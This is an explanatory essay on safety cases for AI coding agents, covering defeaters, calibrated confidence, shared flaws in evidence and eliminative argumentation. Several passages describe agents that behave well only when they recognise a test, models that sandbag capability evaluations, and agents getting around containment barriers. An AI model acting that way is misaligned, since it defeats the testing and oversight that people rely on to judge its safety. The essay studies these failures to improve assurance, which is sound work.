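# Recording what safety evidence for AI agents fails to establish: defeaters, arguments by elimination and calibrated confidence

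## What is being claimed when someone says an AI agent is safe?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by using tools, for example to run commands or send messages. Before a company gives an agent real work, someone usually wants a reason to believe it is safe. Engineers set out such reasons in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their later spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

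The evidence in a safety case always leaves something unshown. A test may not resemble real use, or a conclusion may rest on an assumption that nobody checked. One school of safety engineers lists the specific reasons a case might be wrong, called defeaters, tries to remove them one at a time, and records whatever remains. It is more common to collect favourable results and grow more confident with each one. It is an open question whether listing defeaters makes people's confidence match the facts better. That question can't be asked until the claim is clear, and "the agent is safe" is too vague for anyone to find it true or false.

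### What the claim has to name

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI because agents act directly on their environment and on the systems they connect to. A chatbot's bad advice about a database does harm only if a person follows it, whereas an agent with the right password can itself delete the database.

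Take an invented company that wants to let an agent edit its code and run commands on its machines. Its top claim, meaning the statement that the whole safety case is there to support, is that for six months the agent will make no destructive change outside its assigned task. The company has four pieces of evidence, and all of them look good:

- 3,000 test tasks, in which the agent made no such change
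- two weeks of adversarial testing, in which people tried to provoke one
- a four-week pilot
- a safety report from the agent's supplier

This top claim is better than "the agent is safe" because it specifies a harm and a period. But it doesn't specify the system, the use or the environment, and a change in any of these could make the claim false.

A claim that an AI agent is safe first needs to specify the system it covers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model from a system, which joins one or more models to other components for practical use. For a coding agent, those components include the tools it can call, the memory it carries between sessions, and the permissions on its account. If the company replaces a read-only account with an administrator's, the model stays the same but the agent can do much more damage. *The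 BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2025) builds safety cases around the whole system for AI of every level of capability. In practice, many companies rent the model, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a supplier may update it without notice, so the system a company tested may not be the one it is running.

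Bengio and colleagues define the deployment environment as the use case plus the technical and institutional context. The use case matters because a good record at repairing failing unit tests is weak evidence of how an agent will perform when moving customer records between databases. The institutional context is easy to forget. It includes whether a person looks at each command before it runs, whether backups exist, and whether anyone has ever tried to restore one.

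The harm needs a definition precise enough that two people would count the same events. For example, the company has to decide whether deleting a folder counts as a destructive change if an engineer restores it ten minutes later. It has to decide this before the six months begin, or it will be tempted to decide afterwards in its own favour. Suppose it decides that such a deletion does count. Even a precise definition covers only the harm it names, and this one leaves out leaked passwords and new code with a security hole in it. The top claim also doesn't require the agent to be useful, since an agent that refused every task would satisfy it.

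A safety claim also covers a period. Over six months the code changes, the engineers hand over different kinds of task as they come to trust the agent, and the supplier may release a new version, so a safety case written only on release day goes out of date without anybody noticing. Feakins and colleagues stress that in older industries engineers keep the safety case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system.

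Stated in full, the company's claim would be roughly that the agent will make no destructive change outside its assigned task between 1 January and 30 June. The claim applies to this version of the model, with these tools, this memory and these permissions, fixing bugs and adding features in the main code repository under the present backups and review rules. Suppose the company expects to give the agent about 10,000 tasks in that time.

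### Claims, evidence and the step between them

Lee and colleagues describe a common way of dividing a safety case into three parts. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a test result or a log. The third part is a rule for inferring the claim from the evidence. They call this rule the argument, but "argument" also commonly means the whole chain, so "inference" is a clearer name for the single step.

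In the coding-agent example, the log of the 3,000 test tasks is the evidence for the top claim. The inference from one to the other is roughly that real tasks will be enough like the test tasks, and that the agent will treat them the same way. People tend to leave this inference out. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024), published by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, sketched a case that an AI system lacks the ability to do serious harm by hacking. Feakins and colleagues object that one of its claims, that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, rests directly on evidence with no reasoning in between. A reader of such a case can see the tests and the conclusion, but not what would have to be true for the tests to support the conclusion.

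In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), "the system is safe enough" means "the system does not pose unacceptable risk". Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and no test result can determine this.

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference might be wrong. For example, "None of the 3,000 test tasks gave the agent a password to the live database, and many real tasks will" is a defeater because an engineer can check it and then do something about it. "AI is unpredictable" is too general to count as one.

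Confidence is how strongly someone believes a claim, expressed in words or as a number such as 95%. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often such claims turn out true. If the company held twenty claims of this kind at 95% confidence and nineteen came true, its confidence would match its record. If only twelve came true, it would be badly overconfident. A single claim can't show whether the company is well calibrated. If the agent wipes a database in March, the company may have been overconfident, or this may be the one failure in twenty that 95% confidence allows for. Someone can also be well calibrated without knowing much. For example, a person who gives every agent the same probability, equal to the average success rate, is well calibrated, but those estimates don't help anyone choose between two agents.

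AI developers and governments have so far taken up safety cases only in part. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that it should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Under the same guidelines, a second team member looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent report, and each senior reviewer can veto the run, according to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, as Feakins and colleagues note, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024.

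### Four statements that one clean test run may seem to support

Suppose an engineer at the company reports that the 3,000 test tasks "came back clean". Her colleagues could interpret this as at least four different claims, each requiring evidence that the earlier ones do not.

The weakest claim is that *no failure was seen*. It describes only the past, and it depends on who was looking. To back it up, the company needs complete logs and a check that could have detected the harm. A script that compares only the files named in the task will miss a deleted folder elsewhere on the machine. A check on single actions can also miss harm. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) observes that each step an agent takes can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. The company can test its check by planting destructive changes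 and counting how many the check catches.

A second reading is that *the agent passes this test suite*. This is now a claim about the agent, and it implies that the agent would pass again tomorrow. Because a model's outputs vary, a single run is weak evidence for that, and the company should run the suite several times on a fixed version of the system. It should also write down what counts as a pass before seeing the results. And it needs some reason to think that the tasks and their solutions were not in the model's training data, since a model trained on the answers can score well without this being much evidence of how it would handle new tasks.

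The third is that *the agent will behave this way in use*. This is the one the company wants, because its top claim is a statement of this kind, and the step up to it is the largest of the four. Even under generous assumptions 3,000 tasks don't reach that far. Suppose that real tasks are exactly like the test tasks and that each carries the same independent chance $p$ of a destructive change. The chance of 3,000 clean tasks in a row is then

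$$(1-p)^{3000}.$$

This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.001, so the clean run rules out rates above roughly one in a thousand at the usual 95% level. But a rate of one in a thousand would mean about ten destructive changes over the 10,000 real tasks. To have a 95% chance of completing all 10,000 without one, the company needs $p$ to be about 0.000005 or lower. To establish that at the same 95% level by clean tests alone, it would have to run nearly 600,000 of them. If its check catches only half of all destructive changes, it would need about twice as many.

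Those figures rest on the assumption that the test tasks resemble real ones, which is harder to establish. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. An agent may also behave differently because it can tell that it is being tested, which Casper and colleagues count among the growing obstacles to safety testing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that limited internal use of a long-running model had revealed failures that its pre-release tests missed, and concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. This is one developer's experience with one model, but it is direct evidence that test results can fail to predict behaviour in use. To support the third statement, the company needs to test the agent on tasks from its own backlog, with the same tools, memory and permissions that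 the agent will have in January. It also needs some evidence that the agent acts the same when it has no sign of being watched, and it needs to keep monitoring the agent after release.

Feakins and colleagues complain that much recent work on AI safety cases treats a system as safe because its developer can't find anything wrong with it at release. Aircraft makers, they say, rely on engineering decisions throughout development to reduce the chance of harm, and a test flight without a crash is only one part of their case. The comparison is fair up to a point. As Lee and colleagues observe, nobody engineers a large model line by line, and its developers discover what it can do after they have trained it, so the design record behind a model will be thinner than the one behind a jet engine. But most of what surrounds the model is ordinary engineering, and there the developer can point to its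 decisions, such as which permissions it withheld and where it keeps the backups.

The strongest reading is that *the agent cannot fail*. No number of runs without a failure can establish this, because the next run could still fail. Showing that a failure is impossible takes an argument about the mechanism that prevents it. If the agent's account has no right to write to the live database, and the database enforces that rule, the company can argue that the agent cannot delete customer records through that account. This claim is much narrower than "cannot fail", and it assumes that the agent has no other way into the database. That assumption needs checking, since in 2026 agents got around barriers that their developers had built to contain them. A company can usually say "cannot" only about one named harm and one named barrier, and has to settle for "will not", with a stated confidence, about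 everything else.

### Two ways of reading the same evidence

The company now has its four pieces of evidence and a top claim of the "will behave this way in use" kind. One way to read the evidence is to add it up. The clean test tasks, the adversarial testing, the pilot and the supplier's report each raise confidence, and together they look like a strong case. The other way is by elimination. The engineers ask how each result could look this good if the top claim were false, and list the answers as defeaters, some aimed at the claim, some at the evidence and some at the inference. Perhaps the test tasks never gave the agent a live password. Perhaps the engineers in the pilot approved every command by hand, which they won't keep doing for six months, or the supplier's report covers the model with a different set of tools. The engineers then try to remove each defeater with a new test, a design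 change or a narrower claim, and confidence rises as they succeed. The written case keeps a record of any defeaters that remain. Another thousand clean test tasks of the same sort would add to confidence on the first reading, but they wouldn't remove the defeater about the missing password.

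## Why can more favourable evidence leave confidence too high?

Running more tests reduces the uncertainty that comes from having seen only a sample of what an agent does. For $n$ independent tasks that all end cleanly, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

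$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 3,000 test tasks, this gives the company's earlier bound of 1 in 1,000. Halving the bound takes another 3,000 clean tasks, and halving it again takes another 6,000.

The bound depends on the tasks being independent. If the suite is really 300 tasks, each repeated with ten sets of file names, and the agent treats all ten versions alike, then $n$ is closer to 300. The bound is then 1 in 100, which allows for 100 destructive changes over the 10,000 real tasks instead of 10.

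It also depends on the tests resembling real use. Suppose the agent makes a destructive change in one of every 100 tasks where it has a live password, and never otherwise. If 500 of the 10,000 real tasks come with a live password, the company should expect about five destructive changes. But no test task includes one, so the company could run a million tests without seeing a failure. Its bound would then fall to 3 in a million, or 0.03 destructive changes over the six months, and the extra tests would have made the company more confident in a number that was wrong from the start.

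### Three results with one flaw in common

The company has other evidence besides the test tasks. Whether different kinds of evidence make up for each other's weaknesses depends on what they have in common.

Take the test tasks, the adversarial testing and the pilot. Suppose that each gives a clean result with probability 0.95 if the agent is safe (meaning that the top claim is true) and 0.19 if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds that the agent is safe by the ratio of these two numbers, which is 5. If the company starts from even odds and treats the results as independent, three clean results multiply the odds by

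$$5 \times 5 \times 5 = 125.$$

Odds of 125 to 1 are a probability of 125/126, or 99.2%.

Now suppose the company used the same script to look for destructive changes all three times. There is a 20% chance that the script can't see the kind of damage this agent does, in which case all three results come back clean whatever the agent did. The probability of three clean results is then

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.95^3 \approx 0.886 \quad \text{if the agent is safe,}$$

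$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.19^3 \approx 0.205 \quad \text{if it is not.}$$

From even odds, the probability that the agent is safe is

$$\frac{0.886}{0.886 + 0.205} \approx 81\%.$$

The company's 99.2% was therefore much too high, even though every result was genuine and every result was favourable. Adding more results of the same kind makes the gap wider:

| Clean results | Confidence if independent | Confidence with a 20% chance of a shared flaw |
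|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3% | 73.2% |
| 2 | 96.2% | 80.1% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 81.2% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 80.4% |
| 10 | above 99.99% | 77.2% |
| 20 | above 99.99% | 70.9% |

Confidence, shown in the right-hand column, peaks at three results and then falls. Even a safe agent fails one sound test in twenty in this example, so it would pass twenty sound tests in a row only 36% of the time. A broken script that never reports anything would produce that run every time, so a long unbroken run begins to suggest that the script is broken. If a safe agent always passed sound tests, confidence would level off at 83% instead of falling, however many tests the company ran.

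Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, found a real case of this kind of dependence in 456 published runs of AI agents on a telephone company's customer-service tasks. The benchmark's own scoring failed 231 runs. A separate monitor, which tries to predict failure while a run is in progress, agreed with the benchmark on 161 of them, compared with about 93 expected by chance. Because the two relied on the same labels, Huang counts them as one source of evidence rather than as one method confirming another.

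In the same data, the benchmark passed the other 225 runs, but a checker that compared each run with the company's rules flagged 160 of them. In one run, the agent read that a customer's contract had ended and restored the phone line anyway. The benchmark counted this as a success because it checked only the outcome. Two further methods flagged another 16 runs. Huang does not treat the remaining 49 runs as evidence that the agent followed the rules, because all of the methods may miss the same violations.

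Engineers recognised this difficulty in ordinary software long before AI agents. In *Combining Software Evidence*, Weaver, Despotou and colleagues (2005) wrote that evidence without an argument is "unexplained", and that a top claim doesn't become true just because every item of evidence beneath it is true. They wanted developers to write down the role of each item in the larger set. If a company did this for its three clean results, it would have to record that each was judged by the same script, and someone might notice that all three depend on it.

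### Tests that an agent can recognise

A company can easily replace a faulty script, but an agent that behaves differently under test is harder to deal with because the fault affects almost any test the company can think of.

An agent can notice many signs that a task isn't real, such as a repository with no history, a customer called Test User, or a password in plain view. If it behaves well whenever it notices such signs, its test logs will look the same as those of an agent that always behaves well. Huang proves that if two runs look identical to a checker and only one of them breaks the requirement, the checker must be wrong about one of them. Repeating the tests doesn't help, because they record and omit the same things each time.

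This was a practical concern by 2026, when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. The failures that OpenAI found only through internal use of its long-running model are weaker evidence that models recognise tests, because OpenAI's tests may simply have been too short or too few to reveal them.

Training can make the problem worse. If a developer keeps retraining a model until it passes a set of tests, the score improves by the same amount whether the model has learned to behave well in general or only on tasks that look like those tests.

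Sandbagging, where a model deliberately scores below its real ability, undermines evidence that the model can't do something. For the company this matters most in the supplier's report, which might state that the model is poor at finding ways around access controls. The company would use that to argue that the agent can't get out of its restricted account. If the model was holding back, its low score is no evidence of inability, and neither are further low scores on similar tests.

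A failed test is still informative, since an agent that deletes a database when it suspects a test is unlikely to be safer when it suspects nothing. Clean results lose much more of their value than failures do. The company can make its tests harder to recognise by replaying old tasks from its backlog, and compare the agent's behaviour on these with its behaviour on obviously artificial versions. A large difference would suggest that the agent is responding to the signs of a test, while a small one would be reassuring only to the extent that the agent mistakes the replayed tasks for new work.

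### Writing a case for a conclusion already reached

The shared flaw can be in the people who write the safety case, as well as in the tests or the agent. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to read ambiguous evidence in its favour. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticises safety cases mainly because people who set out to argue that a system is safe are prone to this bias. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she reserves the term "safety case" for such an argument. She writes in her slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, that "there is always a way to argue that something is safe".

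Selective reporting can leave confidence much too high. Suppose a team runs ten independent tests, with the same pass rates as in the earlier calculation, and submits only three passes. A safe agent would almost certainly pass at least three of the ten, but an unsafe one would do so 29% of the time. A reader who knows that seven other tests were run, but not their results, should be about 77% confident that the agent is safe, while a reader who thinks there were only three tests would be 99.2% confident.

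The best-known safety case written in this spirit covered the Nimrod, a fleet of British reconnaissance aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, and a Ministry of Defence team drew it up between 2001 and 2005. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, probably because fuel had reached a very hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry, found that the safety case had missed the main dangers. According to its executive summary, those involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise.

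The Nimrod's thirty years of flying were a long run of favourable evidence, but much of it came from different conditions. Engineers had added a permanent refuelling system in about 1989, the fleet had grown old, and the air force had been flying the aircraft harder since the late 1990s. The record also included a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that people had come to regard as normal, according to Haddon-Cave (2017) in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*.

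Writing down the doubt was not enough in this case. The fatal hazard was on the list as H73, and BAE Systems had left it "Open" and "Unclassified", along with a large share of the other hazards. The ministry's team later rated it "Tolerable", and the people responsible signed the case off despite having a record of the doubt.

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that writers would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. The ministry did not adopt the idea, and Feakins and colleagues list it among the authorities that reviewed and rejected risk cases. Some of the thinking survived in work on safety cases. *MASSC Issue 3*, a British military manual on safety cases for aircraft, recommends cross-examining the existing argument and evidence whenever an aircraft takes on a new kind of operation. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli,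 Kelly and colleagues, 2016) reviewed practice in six British industries and suggested that hospitals might get most from safety cases by using them to set out risks, rather than to demonstrate that a service is acceptably safe.

Leveson's slides go too far in saying that the Nimrod inquiry placed primary responsibility on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave's 2017 speech names seven factors behind the loss, including the outsourced safety case, and calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. His Review concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. That is a criticism of how people wrote this safety case, and it leaves open whether the format encouraged them to write it badly.

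Peter Wilkinson helped develop Britain's safety-case rules for offshore oil and gas. In a review of Leveson's paper, Wilkinson (2011, revised 2014) accepts that confirmation bias is a real danger, but says this is why regulators in Britain and Australia challenge each case so rigorously. He adds that fixed rules have a similar weakness, since a company can follow every rule and wrongly assume it must be safe. He also disputes Leveson's statement that offshore oil and some other industries had much higher accident rates after adopting safety cases, because she gave no source.

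In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Leveson (2014) argues that reviewers suffer from the same bias as writers. She also doubts that every country could afford the reviewers, writing that Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 offshore installations while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. The strength of Wilkinson's reply therefore depends heavily on whether the regulator has the staff and independence to look for faults.

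Other engineers questioned whether the bias is specific to safety cases. In the same discussion, Ladkin (2014) asked why the people who certify civil aircraft, who work without safety cases, don't suffer from it just as badly. A related message, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports that assessors approach the work in much the same way with or without safety cases, and show no sign of a systematic bias. These are the impressions of experienced people, and nobody in the exchange had measured bias in either group. If Ladkin is right, the remedy has to work on any argument that starts from a conclusion, whether or not it is a safety case.

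By 2021 some of the main academic supporters of safety cases had conceded part of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) reject some objections as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. But they call the risk of confirmation bias credible and acknowledge little empirical evidence that safety cases help. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic and considers it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of the bias. Wilkinson cites some favourable evidence, a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra that found good support for the view that Britain's rules improved the identification of hazards, but the review assessed perceived benefits and did not count accidents avoided.

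*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) accepts the point about bias and proposes that engineers building a case also ask why the system might be unsafe. Others can see when they do this badly. If a team has listed no reasons for doubt after a month's work, for example, either the system is unusually safe or the list is incomplete.

### Is adding up the evidence the mistake?

A statistician could fairly object that the only error was treating the three favourable results as independent, and that there was nothing wrong with adding up the evidence. When the calculation allows for the shared script, Bayes' rule gives a sensible 81% for the same results, instead of the earlier 99.2%. On this view, nobody needs a special method of listing defeaters to get that answer.

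The objection is correct but limited. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, describe a case as reasoning from assumptions and evidence to a claim held at a particular level of confidence. Independence is one of those assumptions, and it can be wrong. A statistician can account for a shared flaw without knowing what it is. If she allows a 20% chance that something unspecified makes all the tests come back clean, she gets the same 81%.

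But her confidence would then stop rising. A fourth clean result judged by the same script would move it from 81.2% to 80.9%. After three clean results, the chance that the script is blind has risen from 20% to about 37%, because a blind script makes clean results more likely. There is still a 19% chance that the agent is unsafe, and about 97% of that chance comes from the possibility that the script is blind. If the engineers know that the script is the worry, they can spend an afternoon planting destructive changes of many kinds to see whether it catches them. If this check is conclusive, confidence rises to 99.2% when the script works and drops back to 50% when it doesn't, because the three results then provide no evidence.

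Naming the flaw is therefore more useful than applying an unspecified discount, because it shows the engineers which experiment is worth doing. Unless someone names the flaw, the discount may also be left out of the calculation entirely. A team can apply Bayes' rule without asking whether three results share a script, and a team that wants to release its agent has little reason to ask. This may be why the philosophers Francis Bacon and L. Jonathan Cohen gave so little weight to mere repetition.

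Naming a flaw doesn't guarantee good calibration, because somebody still has to estimate how likely the flaw is, and the company's confidence depends heavily on that estimate. With a 5% chance of a blind script, the company should be 94% confident, and with a 50% chance, only 65%. If the right figure was 1%, the company should have been 98% confident, and the engineer who said 20% made it too cautious. Formulas exist for combining such judgements, but NASA (2016) found that little is known about whether the confidence they produce is trustworthy.

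The jump to 99.2% also assumes that the three results had only the script in common. If there is a further 10% chance of some other shared flaw, confirming that the script works raises confidence to only 89%. That other flaw could easily be test recognition, which planting destructive changes would not detect. A script that catches every deletion will still find none during tests if the agent deletes files only when the work is real.

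## How does an argument by elimination work?

An argument by elimination supports a claim by removing the reasons for doubting it. Engineers call the method eliminative argumentation, and philosophers call the older idea behind it eliminative induction. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon's *Novum Organum* (1620). In Jonathan Bennett's version of the book, reproduced in Ruby's LessWrong post *The Baconian Method*, Bacon calls listing positive instances "a childish affair" because one contrary instance can overturn the conclusion and people tend to rely on the few facts that are easiest to get. He wanted investigators to make "rejections and exclusions" first, and to draw a positive conclusion only after enough of them. For example, if an agent sometimes deletes files on tasks where it has no live password, engineers can reject the idea that having the password is what causes deletions.

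The philosopher of science Norton (2002) also objects, in *A Survey of Inductive Generalization*, that a list of instances provides no measure of how strongly it supports the conclusion. Even the 3/n bound on failure rates depends on assumptions about the tasks as well as on the count.

### Why repetition doesn't cover a new circumstance

L. Jonathan Cohen, an Oxford philosopher, developed Bacon's idea into a theory of how tests support a generalisation. Levi (2008), in *Laurence Jonathan Cohen*, explains that the theory starts from a list of relevant variables (circumstances that might make a difference), ranked by importance. The weakest test checks the generalisation under normal circumstances. The next test tries every variant of the most important variable, and each harder test adds the next variable on the list. Support rises by one grade each time the generalisation survives a harder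 test, so repeating a test it has already passed adds no support.

The company might decide that the most important variable is whether the task includes a live password, and the next most important is whether a person approves each command. None of its 3,000 test tasks included a live password, so on Cohen's theory they all count as one test at the lowest grade.

When an agent fails a test at a higher grade, the support from lower grades remains. If the agent behaves well with every kind of password but fails when nobody approves its commands, the earlier tests still support a claim about supervised work. According to Levi, Cohen thought scientists treat laws similarly, keeping a law when data seem to contradict it and working out more exactly where it applies.

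One of Cohen's main examples was Karl von Frisch's research on bees. In the early 1910s many biologists believed that bees were colour-blind. Von Frisch trained bees to feed at a coloured card, but a colour-blind bee could also have learned to find the card by its brightness. He therefore set the coloured card among grey ones, in 30 shades at first, and tested the bees with no food on any card. *Mechanisms, functions and ecology of colour vision in the honeybee* (Hempel de Ibarra, Vorobyev and Menzel, 2014) explains his reasoning that one of the greys would match the colour in brightness, so a colour-blind bee would confuse the two cards. The bees told the coloured card apart from the greys. If he had used only one grey card, much darker than the coloured one, a colour-blind bee could have passed every time, and repeating the test would not have exposed the mistake.

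Von Frisch later argued that returning bees dance to show others the direction of food. American biologists led by A. M. Wenner replied that the other bees find the food by smell alone. *Decoding the Language of the Bee* (von Frisch, 1973), his Nobel lecture, describes an experiment that changed the dance but not the smells. He put plates with the same scent in four directions from the hive, one of them towards the food. Then he laid the hive on its side and screened off the sky, so the dancers couldn't orient by gravity or the sun. They danced in all directions, and the other bees visited all four plates. When he turned the hive upright, the bees were soon arriving only in the direction of the food. The scented plates had not changed, so smell alone can't explain the difference, although smell clearly does guide bees when the dance is no help.

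He tested whether landmarks guided the bees in the same way. In 1949, after some bees had been feeding 200 m west of their hive, his team moved the hive to unfamiliar country 5 km away, where none of the old landmarks was in sight. They set out bowls in four directions and caught each bee as it arrived, so that none could return and recruit others. Of 29 marked bees, 27 found a bowl within three hours, and 20 of those chose the one in the west.

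The method works only if the right variables are on the list. The dancing bees made consistent errors at certain hours, and after years of observation von Frisch and his colleague Martin Lindauer found an explanation that seemed acceptable. Lindauer and his student H. Martin then discovered that the real cause was the earth's magnetic field, and that the errors disappeared when they screened it out. According to von Frisch, researchers had long rejected the idea that magnetism affected how animals navigate.

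### The three kinds of defeater

Between 2012 and 2015 the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University with US defence funding, turned elimination into a method for safety cases. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, combined it with work on defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion follows from the evidence unless some exception applies. They write a step of this kind as

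$$\text{if } E \text{ then (usually) } C \text{ unless } R, S, T, \ldots$$

Here $E$ is the evidence, $C$ is the claim, and $R$, $S$ and $T$ are defeaters. The dots stand for unlisted exceptions, and the three engineers accept that the list will never be complete.

They divide defeaters into three kinds and illustrate them with an argument adapted from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin: Harry was born in Bermuda, so Harry is a British citizen.

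- A **rebutting defeater** is a reason why the claim is false. Harry may have renounced his citizenship.
- An **undermining defeater** is a reason why the evidence is wrong. Harry may have been born in London.
- An **undercutting defeater** is a reason why the claim may not follow even though the evidence is right. Harry's parents may both have been foreigners who had not settled in Bermuda, in which case being born there did not make him a citizen.

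If the undercutting defeater is true, Harry might still be British, since he could have applied for citizenship later, but his birthplace would no longer be a reason to think so.

Goodenough and colleagues apply this to a small program with four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains an error that makes it fail every time it runs. One successful test runs three of the four blocks and removes three rebutting defeaters. Repeating that test would never run the fourth block.

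They hold that if 15,000 clean tests are enough to remove a doubt about the failure rate, another 15,000 add no confidence. A statistician would disagree, because the extra tests halve the upper bound on the failure rate, from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000. For the extra tests to count under this method, engineers would have to write down a stricter claim, with a doubt that only all 30,000 tests could remove.

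### From a claim to its doubts, and to doubts about the evidence

In *Eliminative Induction* (2013), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein apply the method to the keypad of a medical device. The claim is that the design deals with the ways a keypad can cause typing errors. They ask what would make this false and list three design faults: a user may press two keys at once, users may read the markings differently, or one press may register twice. They then state the inference rule that if the design deals with all the identified faults, it deals with typing errors. This rule has an undercutting defeater, which is that the list may leave out a fault.

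Each fault then leads to a narrower claim with its own doubts. Take the claim that the markings are unambiguous. Expert reviewers might find an ambiguity, or users might make errors because of one. The evidence against these doubts is a review that found no ambiguities and logs with no user errors. The engineers then consider doubts about this evidence. The reviewers may have looked at an old version of the design, or the logs may be inaccurate. Even accurate logs may come from too few trials, or from unusual users or conditions.

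In principle, one could keep raising doubts forever. Goodenough and colleagues stop when they judge that no further doubt is credible, which they admit is a decision and not a proof. In their example, they leave two doubts open, about unusual users and unusual conditions, and show both on the diagram. They also hold that a successful test is "meaningless" unless someone says which doubt it removes.

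The Software Engineering Institute's *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015) applies the same questions to mathematical proofs used as evidence. For instance, a flawless proof may apply only to a simplified model of the software, so engineers also need a reason to think that the real software behaves like the model.

The company with the coding agent can work in the same way to support the claim that the agent will not destroy customer records on the 500 or so real tasks that come with a live database password. One engineer raises a rebutting defeater, that the agent might delete records it mistakes for duplicates while fixing a bug. To test this, the team replays 400 old tasks against a copy of the database, and the checking script reports no lost records.

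Another engineer asks whether the script can read the database. This is an undermining defeater, because if the script can't, its report is not evidence that no records were lost. The team deletes 50 records by hand, and the script misses every one. They rewrite the script until it detects all 50, run the 400 tasks again, and still find no lost records.

The evidence is now much better, but the claim may not follow from it. The copy has no customers and its newest record is three weeks old, so the agent could have worked out that it was being tested. This possibility is an undercutting defeater, because the 400 clean results would be accurate and the agent might still delete records from the live database. The team can't think of a test that would settle this. Even without this doubt, 400 clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 133, and a rate of 1 in 133 would mean nearly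 four incidents over 500 tasks.

When engineers can't remove a defeater, Goodenough and colleagues see only two choices, to fix the system or to change the claim. If a device fails in the cold, its makers can repair it or tell people not to use it below freezing. The company does both. It gives the agent a new account that can read customer records and add new ones, and the database refuses any request from that account to alter or delete a record. A person handles tasks that need such a change, so the claim no longer covers them. The agent's behaviour in tests now matters much less. But the new barrier raises a new doubt, because the agent might find another password. An engineer searches the machines the agent can reach and finds an administrator's password in an old configuration file. The company cancels that password and searches again.

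### How one open doubt affects the whole case

Assurance 2.0 is a more recent method for building assurance cases, which are like safety cases but can concern any property of a system. Engineers write a positive argument as a tree of claims with evidence at the bottom, and use defeaters mainly to challenge it (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024, *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*).

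A defeater can be exploratory or exact. An exploratory defeater is a comment on the argument. It can point to any part of the tree and can start as vaguely as "I think there's something missing here", as long as someone later sharpens or dismisses it. An exact defeater is a step within the argument and states the precise opposite of the claim it points to. For the claim that the agent will not destroy customer records, "the agent may find another password" is exploratory and "the agent will destroy customer records" is exact.

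Every claim in the tree is true, false or unsupported, and so is every defeater. The effect of a defeater on its target depends on its type:

| The defeater is | Target of an exploratory defeater | Target of an exact defeater |
|---|---|---|
| False | Stands as if nobody had raised the doubt | True |
| Unsupported, for example because nobody has looked into it | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| True | Unsupported | False |

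Even if an exploratory defeater is true, the claim it targets may not be false, because the two may not be exact opposites. For example, the agent may be able to find another password but never use it.

A claim further up the tree is true only if all the claims it rests on are true. If nobody has yet searched for other passwords, the claim that the agent has no other way into the database is unsupported, and so are the claim that it will not destroy customer records and the top claim about destructive changes. The 3,000 clean test tasks do not change this, because an open doubt overrides any favourable evidence for the same claim.

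The engineers can close the doubt in three ways. If a search finds no other password, and they can show that the search was thorough, they have refuted the defeater, which restores the claims above it. They can keep the record of the search for later reviewers who raise the same doubt. If the search finds another password, they have sustained the defeater and must change the argument, and perhaps the system too. They can also accept the doubt as a residual risk and record why it is small enough to tolerate.

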